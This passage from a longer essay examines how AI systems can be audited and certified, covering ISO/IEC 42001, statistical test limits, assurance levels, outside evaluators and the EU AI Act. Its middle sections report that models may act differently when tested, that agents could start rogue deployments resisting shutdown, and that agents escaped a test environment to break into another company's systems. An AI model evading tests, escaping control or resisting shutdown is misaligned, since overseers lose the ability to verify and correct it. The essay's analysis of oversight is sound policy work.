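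Buyers are similarly limited. Airlines want aircraft that do not crash, but they also want cheap pilot training, and Boeing sold the MAX partly on the promise that 737 pilots would need little extra training. The airlines' wish for cheap training therefore added to the pressure to say less about MCAS. A buyer reliably enforces a safety standard only if a breach would harm the buyer or someone who can hold it liable.

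*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using both kinds of private pressure on AI companies, from buyers and from insurers. Governments would make audits a condition of buying AI systems and require the companies they buy from to have explicit insurance for AI risks. Regulators would decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such risks from ordinary policies. An insurer that has excluded AI losses does not have to pay claims for an unsafe model, so it has no financial reason to send an inspector.

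## Can an AI system be certified?

Any certificate depends on four conditions: the object stays the same, different assessors would measure the requirements alike, test results carry over to ordinary use, and the people running the tests are competent. A boiler inspector who returns after a year, for example, finds the same boiler. The code states how thick the steel must be, and the inspector knows how to apply the code and measure the steel with a gauge.

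AI meets these conditions unevenly. A certifier could verify today that a company restricts who can copy its model weights, or that a named version of a model makes few errors on a particular task. Nobody can yet certify that a general-purpose model is safe, because people use such models for almost anything and experts have not agreed on how to measure their safety.

### A model, a system or a developer

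The model is the easiest object to hold fixed because it is a file of weights, and a certifier can keep a digital fingerprint of the file to check later that nobody has changed it. But few people use a model on its own. They use a deployed system, which adds input and output filters, tools such as web search, often a memory of earlier conversations, and standing instructions from the developer, the company that builds the model, guards its weights and decides when to release it.

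A good result for one of these may be weak evidence about the others. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in a chat window may still help if other software splits the job into harmless-looking steps. A model with dangerous abilities may do little harm behind strong controls. An auditor makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error when they are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For instance, a company might guard its public product well but give an internal version much broader permissions. Or it might secure its public interface but protect its weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

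Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. This makes sense if the goal is to learn how dangerous the company is, but a company changes even more often than a single system does. It runs many models at once, and it can change a system without changing the model, by adding a tool, relaxing a filter or sending some questions to a cheaper model. An accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

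One proposed solution is a live certificate that would name the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the model, and would become invalid if any of these changed materially. However, there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material. If every small edit cancelled the certificate, no company could keep one for long, but if the developer decided which edits mattered, a certificate could remain valid after it no longer described the system.

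### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

When an AI system keeps changing, one option is to certify how the organisation manages the changes. The main standard for this, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for providing or using AI. These cover risk, data quality, security and the checking of algorithms, among other matters.

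Two companies that sell medical chatbots could both earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if one releases a new version only when fewer than one answer in 100,000 is dangerous and the other accepts one in 100. Both would write down their limit, make someone responsible for measuring it and review it every year, but the standard sets no performance level for the chatbot itself. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same gap.

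The standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. It covers conflicts of interest, technical competence, the length of audits, surveillance after certification, and the suspension and withdrawal of certificates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the certification market is new.

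Certifiers audit companies' AI management systems, and accreditation bodies can already use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess those certifiers. But the audits examine how a company is run. Even when applied perfectly, 42006 can show only that a certifier is good at auditing management systems.

The rules on audit length also reflect this focus. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) bases audit time partly on how many people work on the organisation's AI. That makes sense for an audit of how people work, but a small team can build a powerful model.

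A 42001 certificate can count towards a separate scheme that certifies AI products, which saves the product certifier from repeating some of the work. Someone would still have to write the requirements for the product.

### An emotion reader passes its own test

*RIOT* is an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A webcam records the viewer's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the story changes accordingly. The EU's AI Act classes emotion recognition as a high-risk use. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a version of this software with the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from a German research organisation. They had built that version themselves, so in ISO/IEC's terms the assessment was a self-declaration.

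1. They rebuilt the original software, because its developers had abandoned it and nobody could correct its faults.
2. They analysed the risks and chose to assess reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. They left out other dimensions with the same level of risk for lack of time.
3. They tested the rebuilt model and found problems that the original documentation had not revealed.
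4. They trained a larger model on more images, with labels for apparent gender, race and age.
5. They completed the questionnaire again for the new model, which passed on both dimensions.

The tests in step 3 were worth doing because they showed a weakness that accuracy, the main measure in the old documentation, did not. The rebuilt model classified about 54% of faces correctly, which seems tolerable with four emotions to choose from. But it rated the four emotions as almost equally likely for nearly every face. Its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when an even split would be 25%, and its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38 out of a possible 1.39.

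The new model was right 68% of the time, above the required 60%, and its confidence rose to 79%. Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence as an improvement in reliability, but this is only partly right, because a reliable model's confidence should match its accuracy. If 79% is the average over all its answers, the new model is overconfident.

The fairness result also depended on judgement. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for African-American faces, a gap that Autischer and colleagues considered acceptable. It was only 46% for people aged 70 or over. The researchers reported this openly but did not fix it, because they could not find more training images and did not expect the installation to attract many older people. That may be reasonable for an art installation, but a hospital would be making a serious mistake if it bought the software because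 it had "passed".

The pass had no legal effect. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the harmonised standards for the AI Act were unfinished, so the system could not gain the presumption of conformity. Completing a questionnaire does not replace the assessment procedure and formal declaration that the Act requires. The exercise was useful mainly as engineering advice, since it led to a better model.

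### What 3,000 clean tests can show

The emotion reader fails often enough that a few thousand images give a good estimate of its error rate, but rare failures are much harder to rule out.

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and a tester runs *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

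(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such trials, the limit is 0.1%. If people use the system a million times a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day.

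| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the trials cannot establish that. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Whether a failure rate of 0.1% is good enough depends on the failure. It would be acceptable for a chatbot that recommends too much salt, but far too high for one that tells people to take a fatal dose of medicine. Running a large number of trials is affordable for software, whereas no laboratory would test three million kettles to destruction. A person or program still has to judge whether each answer is a failure, and programs can make mistakes too.

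### When real use differs from the test

The 3/*n* rule assumes the trials are independent. If a tester takes 300 questions and rewords each one ten times, the 3,000 trials may provide little more information than the original 300, and the limit could be closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

A trial must also run for as many steps as a real task. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error at each step, independently of the other steps. If it takes 200 steps to finish a task as an agent, the chance of at least one harmful error is about 18%.

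The most doubtful assumption is that the trials are a random sample of real use. Customers write in unexpected languages, paste in long documents and connect the system to software the tester has never seen. Some of them want the system to fail. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets past a safeguard. A test of 3,000 random prompts would miss the weakness about 97% of the time. But an attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and share it with others, and for them the safeguard fails close to 100% of the time.

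Testers can respond by attacking the system themselves, as security firms do with computer networks. Laboratories similarly strain a kettle's handle to test it, but engineers know which forces break handles, whereas people keep finding new ways to defeat an AI system's safeguards. A skilled attack finds more weaknesses than random prompts do, but it doesn't give a failure rate. If the attack fails, the certifier learns only that this team found no weaknesses in the time it had.

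Models may also behave differently when tested. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports evidence that models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking.

An update is a further problem, because all 3,000 trials were of the old version. The developer may have good engineering reasons to think the new version is no worse, but the 3/*n* rule does not apply to it until someone tests it. Regular retests help to some extent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an American scheme that combines an examination of a company's security controls with certification of its AI agents, including technical tests every quarter. If a developer updated an agent every month, two of every three versions would still be replaced without being tested.

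### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can learn more if the developer gives them access to its records, its staff and the model's internals. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of frontier AI audits with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor can see and how much it must take on trust.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. In each area, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law, and industry best practice.

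| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; training and test logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
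| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internals; training data; any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of sites | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at both levels are better at catching mistakes than lies. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts what the company says, so an audit of that kind would not have exposed PIP's breast implants. AAL-2 auditors do verify that the model they examined is the one customers receive, and that kind of check would have been useful in PIP's case.

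Most evaluations at the end of 2025 did not reach even AAL-1. Evaluators usually had the same access as ordinary customers, tested a system once and worked under confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues name one exception, which they count among the first AAL-1 audits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Three of the proposal's many co-authors work at METR. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not consider work at this level an audit at all.

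### What outside assessors did in 2026

The broadest assessment since the proposal is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and confidential information on how it used and monitored them.

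METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to shut them down. It expected this to change substantially within months, so a finding like this needs an expiry date more than most certificates do. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the published report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could remove confidential details, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its main conclusions. This is a milder form of the problem with Gujarat's auditors, because an evaluator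 that depends on voluntary access has an interest in being invited back.

The exercise seems to fall between the first two levels of the AAL scale. It examined companies' internal practices, as an AAL-2 audit would, but the assessment period was only a month and METR relied heavily on information the companies chose to share.

METR also showed that an evaluator can publish unfavorable findings. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the models could still be safe. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. No certificate depended on the outcome, so the main penalty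 Anthropic faced for a weak argument was public embarrassment.

Outside assessors had less freedom after a real incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits on the investigation. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

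*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a simple way to show when an assessor's access was limited. Its prototype has four overall ratings, and the lowest means that the assessor did not have enough access. If insufficient access leaves even one part of the system unrated, the whole system gets the lowest rating, so a developer can't improve its rating by withholding unfavorable files.

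### How much access does an auditor need?

Developers have good reasons to limit access, including trade secrets and users' privacy. Goyal and colleagues tested whether developers could offer auditors a substitute for that access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model's internals each could access, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had.

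- The first task was to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a view of the model's internals.
- In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting this.
- The auditors also had to detect lies by four large language models. A view of one internal layer brought most of the benefit. When the auditors met kinds of lie that they had not trained on, a deeper view did not always help, but more computing power did.

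A developer that will not open up its model could instead let an auditor run many more queries in a fairness audit. This would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspected the developer of cheating. The exact trade-offs may not apply to frontier models, because the first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers trained for the experiment. Another auditing method might do better with the same resources.

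Auditors may need more than queries and files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, who can explain which documents matter.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends placing evaluators inside companies, with the same access as the staff who assess similar risks. They would work continuously, so they could follow updates instead of examining a version that customers no longer use. The drawback is that evaluators could become too familiar with the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called a similar plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In clothing factories, auditors who returned to the same site were more lenient, which supports her concern.

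### Should accreditation wait for agreed methods?

If audits become more important, buyers and governments will want to know which auditors to trust. Desai complains that a White House agreement with AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of assessors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, but she is right that the agreement leaves a gap by not defining who is qualified.

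Brundage and colleagues propose a new accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's credentials. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Its funding would weaken the financial tie between evaluators and the companies they check, which accreditation alone does not do.

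The argument for waiting is that accreditors need something definite to assess. When they visit a laboratory that tests kettles, they watch someone pull on a handle and check the work against a written procedure. There is no equally settled procedure for testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, and Brundage and colleagues agree that the field lacks accepted criteria that are detailed enough.

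Accreditation without such a procedure can do harm. UKAS could confirm that the certifier of Grenfell Tower's cladding had covered fire behaviour, but not whether it had done so properly. An accreditor of AI evaluators could easily end up confirming only that they had covered "cyberattacks" or "deception". Early accreditation might also make today's methods hard to replace, just as researchers are discovering their weaknesses. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government judged accreditation premature without agreed methods.

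Supporters of starting certification now argue that many useful claims do not depend on unsettled science. An assessor can find out who can copy a model's weights, whether those people need a second proof of identity, and whether managers followed the company's own checklist before a release. The assessor can also rerun a sample of the developer's tests to check the published results. Security firms already do much of this work for other industries, and two competent assessors would usually reach the same answer.

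The history of boilers also supports starting early, since Hartford's inspectors surely learned a great deal before the ASME code existed. But Hartford had to pay when its inspectors were wrong, and an exploding boiler left little doubt about the mistake. An AI evaluator may never find out that it missed a dangerous ability, and if it does find out, it usually pays nothing.

Certification should start with security, documentation and process, and assessors should be accredited only for those tasks. The main danger is that customers will read too much into a certificate, as many users probably did with TRUSTe's privacy seal. A certificate for the protection of model weights should therefore be named for that, and the developer should not put "certified safe AI" on its website.

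Early certification would also be useless without enough people to do it. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Certifying security alone takes far fewer kinds of expert than judging a frontier developer as a whole.

Accreditors already limit each laboratory to a published list of tests, so they could approve AI evaluators for a few tests at first and add others later. They could add a test for a dangerous ability once two laboratories regularly reach the same conclusion about the same version of a model without seeing each other's results. They would also need evidence that the test predicts what happens in real use, since the laboratories could agree and both be wrong.

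## The EU AI Act: standards with legal effect, mostly checked by the provider

The EU regulated AI before experts had agreed how to test for most of what the law requires. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses and sets requirements for those it classes as high-risk, on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and training data. The European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards to supply the technical detail, and Article 40 of the Act gives systems that meet those standards the usual presumption of conformity.

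How much outside checking a system gets depends on its purpose. Most high-risk systems need no outside check before sale, because the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, assesses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026, 25 days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

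Software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates falls under employment, the fourth of eight areas of high-risk use listed in Annex III of the Act. Providers in areas two to eight follow a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI, in which no notified body takes part. This rule is in Article 43, which is included in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

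1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation and decides whether the tool complies.
3. It checks that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

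This is close to what a kettle maker does. If no harmonised standard exists, the procedure stays the same, still with no outside checker, but the provider loses the presumption of conformity. The law is then harder to follow, because the provider must work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is and defend its answer if an authority asks.

Before this, the provider also decides whether its system is high-risk. The Act exempts a system in one of the eight areas if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs to a single file format might qualify, but the ranking tool would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament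 and the Council kept a simplified version, according to Cooley (2026).

### A system that searches a crowd for faces

Another company might sell a system that scans a stadium crowd for the faces of banned fans, in a country where this is legal. This system would fall under biometrics, the first area in Annex III. That area covers identifying people at a distance, sorting them by their physical features and reading their emotions, but not a phone that checks its owner's face.

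For these systems, the assessment procedure under Article 43 depends on the provider's use of harmonised standards. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements, it can choose between internal control and an assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. It must use a notified body if the standards do not exist or if it has applied only part of them. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part. When standards are not delivered, the Commission can write "common specifications" that count as a substitute.

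Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can see the training and test data, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. If all other reasonable methods fail, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters. In 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had much less access. The certificate lasts at most four years, and the notified body audits the provider periodically during that time. It has much the same duty to act on breaches as it does for medical devices.

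The provider may choose any notified body with the right designation, so it can look for a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. For police, immigration and asylum systems, however, a public authority acts as the notified body.

Until the standards are finished, a biometric system needs an outside assessment. After that, a provider that applies them fully can assess itself. Legislators may have reasoned that an outside assessor adds less when a detailed standard leaves less room for judgement. That makes sense if the standard's tests give the same result whoever runs them. But the provider would still decide whether it had applied the standard correctly, and a provider with something to hide would choose to assess itself.

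The emotion reader from Karen Palmer's film would also fall under these rules. Without harmonised standards, its makers could not rely on a self-assessment once the rules apply.

### AI inside a medical device

A third route applies to AI that is part of a regulated product. For example, software that marks possible tumours on a mammogram is a medical device, and medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess it. The Act adds its own requirements to that assessment, so the manufacturer does not go through a separate procedure for the AI.

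The device's notified body can check the AI requirements if authorities confirmed, when they approved the body for medical devices, that it has the independence and AI expertise the Act requires. The body must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. One application can cover both designations where the product law provides for it.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards in full. The amended Act keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

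The amendment moved machinery from this route to a group of products regulated under their own sector's law. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

| System | Assessor if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | Assessor if the AI standards are missing | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | Provider | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
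| Face search for a stadium | Provider or notified body | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Face search for the police | Provider or public authority | Public authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Mammogram software that needs a notified body as a device | Notified body | Notified body | 2 August 2028 |

### Why the dates moved

The requirements were originally due to apply to the recruitment tool and the biometric system on 2 August 2026, and to AI in products a year later. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the two bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

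Member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act and designate notified bodies. An authority has to specify which kinds of AI a notified body may assess, but the EU had no common list of codes for this until the 2026 amendment. The list distinguishes between product laws, types of biometric system and AI technologies. A body could therefore be competent to assess emotion recognition from images but not AI agents, which have a separate code.

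The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Without it, companies would have had to comply with requirements that nobody had translated into technical terms, and some biometric providers would have needed a notified body when few or none were available. But private committees, by missing their deadlines, effectively decided when the law would apply.

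Legislators could have relied on common specifications instead of standards. The European Commission told the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any common specifications at that stage, though it might issue guidance. It preferred to help the committee finish the standards, because standards reflect a consensus of industry and other groups.

The delay will have effects after 2027, because the high-risk rules generally do not cover systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. If a company sells the first copy of its recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without an assessment. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption could last years for a simple scoring program, but it may not last long for software that its makers redesign every few months. Systems meant for public authorities must comply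 by 2 August 2030 even if they never change.

### One finished standard

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The presumption of conformity took effect only when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal, on 14 October according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The other standards in the Commission's request were still in development that month.

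EN 18286 sets requirements for the organisation that provides an AI system. It helps the maker of the recruitment tool with the first step of internal control, but it does not specify how accurate the tool must be. It also does not seem to let the provider of the stadium system use self-assessment, because Article 43 requires harmonised standards that cover the requirements for the system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight. The duty to have a quality management system is in a different part of the Act.

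The Commission had decided that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 could not do the same job, partly because it defines risk differently. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, while ISO management standards usually define it by the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A recruitment tool that unfairly rejects older applicants harms them, but it might pose little risk to its maker's objectives if customers keep buying it.

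It is unclear how many notified bodies had been designated under the Act by late 2026. Experience with medical devices suggests that designation will be slow. If a notified body for medical devices waits until the January 2028 deadline to apply under the AI Act, authorities will have about six months to process the application before the rules for AI in products begin to apply.

### Who decides what is fair?

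Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. Whether it should pass is a question about discrimination, which engineers have no special authority to answer. Critics of the Act object that a private committee may decide such questions when it writes a threshold or a test method into a harmonised standard.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the EU's Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee's work and that the public had a right to know whom the experts represented. The committee, known as JTC 21, follows a code of conduct that restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not have the experts' affiliations either.

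The Commission replied that drafting technical requirements takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also said that seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on the committee to explain the law, and that it reviews each finished standard and can refuse to cite it. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object. The EU also funds consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business groups to take part in standards work. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on all subjects, including AI.

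The Commission also cited a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. This weakens the claim that industry dominates, but outsiders cannot check the figure without the members' affiliations. A head count also does not show who writes the drafts, and an employee paid to spend two days a week on committee work can do far more than a volunteer from a charity.

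The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she suggested ways for it to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, not whether a private committee should make these choices at all.

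Timing also limits public influence. The Commission holds that the public has a right to free access to harmonised standards only once it has cited them in the Official Journal. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, but the minutes and working papers that would explain a disputed threshold remain confidential. Publishing them, with the experts' affiliations, would take little effort and help people object while the committee can still change the text.

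### Standards too general to test

The committee could avoid deciding what is fair by requiring the provider to set and justify its own limit for differences between groups. But two assessors could then reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. Under their checklist, others should be able to reproduce the tests, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it.

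EN 18286 fits that last point awkwardly because it covers a company's processes, but the Act requires a quality management system, and ANEC supports the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into practical processes that someone can verify. For example, an auditor can check whether a company tests its recruitment tool for bias before each release. The unfinished standards will still have to set a limit on that bias or leave the provider to decide how much is acceptable.

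A standard can be useful without setting a universal pass mark. It could specify how to measure error rates for men and women, how many cases to include and how to report the uncertainty. Legislators or regulators could then set the limit. This division of work would suit the committee's expertise, and an outsider could repeat the provider's test even while the limit was still in dispute.

### Seven areas out of eight

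Providers assess their own systems in education, credit, access to public benefits and every other Annex III area except biometrics. Self-assessment is a doubtful choice for recruitment because the people harmed can seldom detect the harm. A rejected applicant does not see how the tool ranked the others, and the employer mostly sees the candidates the tool recommended, so discrimination may be visible only across thousands of results.

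The fines are also small for small companies. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat bigger firms. A recruitment start-up with a turnover of €5 million therefore risks a fine of at most €150,000. If proper testing and documentation cost it €200,000, the fine alone would not make compliance worthwhile, even if the breach were certain to be discovered.

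A market surveillance authority can also take the tool off the market, which could end all the start-up's European sales. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a provider's documents through the surveillance authority. These powers make *L* large enough to matter, but someone still has to suspect that something is wrong with the tool.

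Defenders of self-assessment can point to the shortage of assessors. If every recruitment tool had to be assessed by a notified body, its maker might have to wait behind medical device manufacturers, many of whom already wait more than a year. Small companies would suffer most. The US Defense Department suspended its compulsory cybersecurity assessments over similar concerns.

The Act lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas after considering how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies are available. In the meantime, authorities could test a random sample of recruitment tools each year. This would require far fewer assessors than extending the procedure, and every provider would know that its tool might be tested.

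### A kettle does not learn

Another objection is that the EU has applied a procedure designed for manufactured goods to software that changes after sale. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Systems that keep learning can change without a new assessment if the provider described the changes in advance.

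This compromise is reasonable for software with a narrow task. The maker of the mammogram program can state beforehand that it will retrain the program on new images and accept the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. A notified body can check both the plan and the results.

The provider of the recruitment tool decides whether a change is substantial, and no notified body reviews the decision. The provider also has an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as possible. The original documentation may contain little information about how the tool behaves after ten updates, or with applicants from a country where nobody tested it.

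The procedure also depends on the provider defining an intended purpose for the system. That works well for a tumour detector but badly for a general chatbot that an employer uses to screen job applicants. The Act can treat a company that gives a general system a high-risk purpose as its new provider, which must then assess it. The 2026 amendment requires the original developer to help that company with documents and technical access, unless the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

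### General-purpose models and their code of practice

Separate rules have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. All providers of these models must meet documentation and copyright requirements, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

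These models need no CE mark and no notified body. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them. It relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 after consultation with companies, academics and civil society. A company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, but unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show by other means that they comply.

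The code's safety chapter asks companies to write a framework for managing systemic risk and to divide responsibility for that risk internally. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, describes four roles: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. Each role needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. This division could help a company catch its own mistakes, but Boeing's experience shows that employees who find a problem also need a safe way to report it outside their own unit.

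The code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also do so if it searches early and cannot find qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

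The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies a reason not to search hard for one. The company also chooses the evaluator. The code goes further than California's SB 53, which has no such requirement, but it lacks most of the protections that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It can demand documents from a provider and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The provider may have to give the evaluators access to the model through an interface, or to its source code. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

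Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €500 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million by either measure. As a share of revenue, that is roughly 15 times SB 53's maximum penalty per violation for a company at that law's revenue threshold.

The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office further powers over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company refuses an inspection, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

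If one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and assigns it to a notified body. The provider pays that body directly, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the assignment if it does the work badly. The body therefore has much less reason to please the provider, so this arrangement is better than the one for the stadium system, whose maker picks its own assessor.

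The AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By early December it had held them for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how willing it will be to use them against a large developer. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

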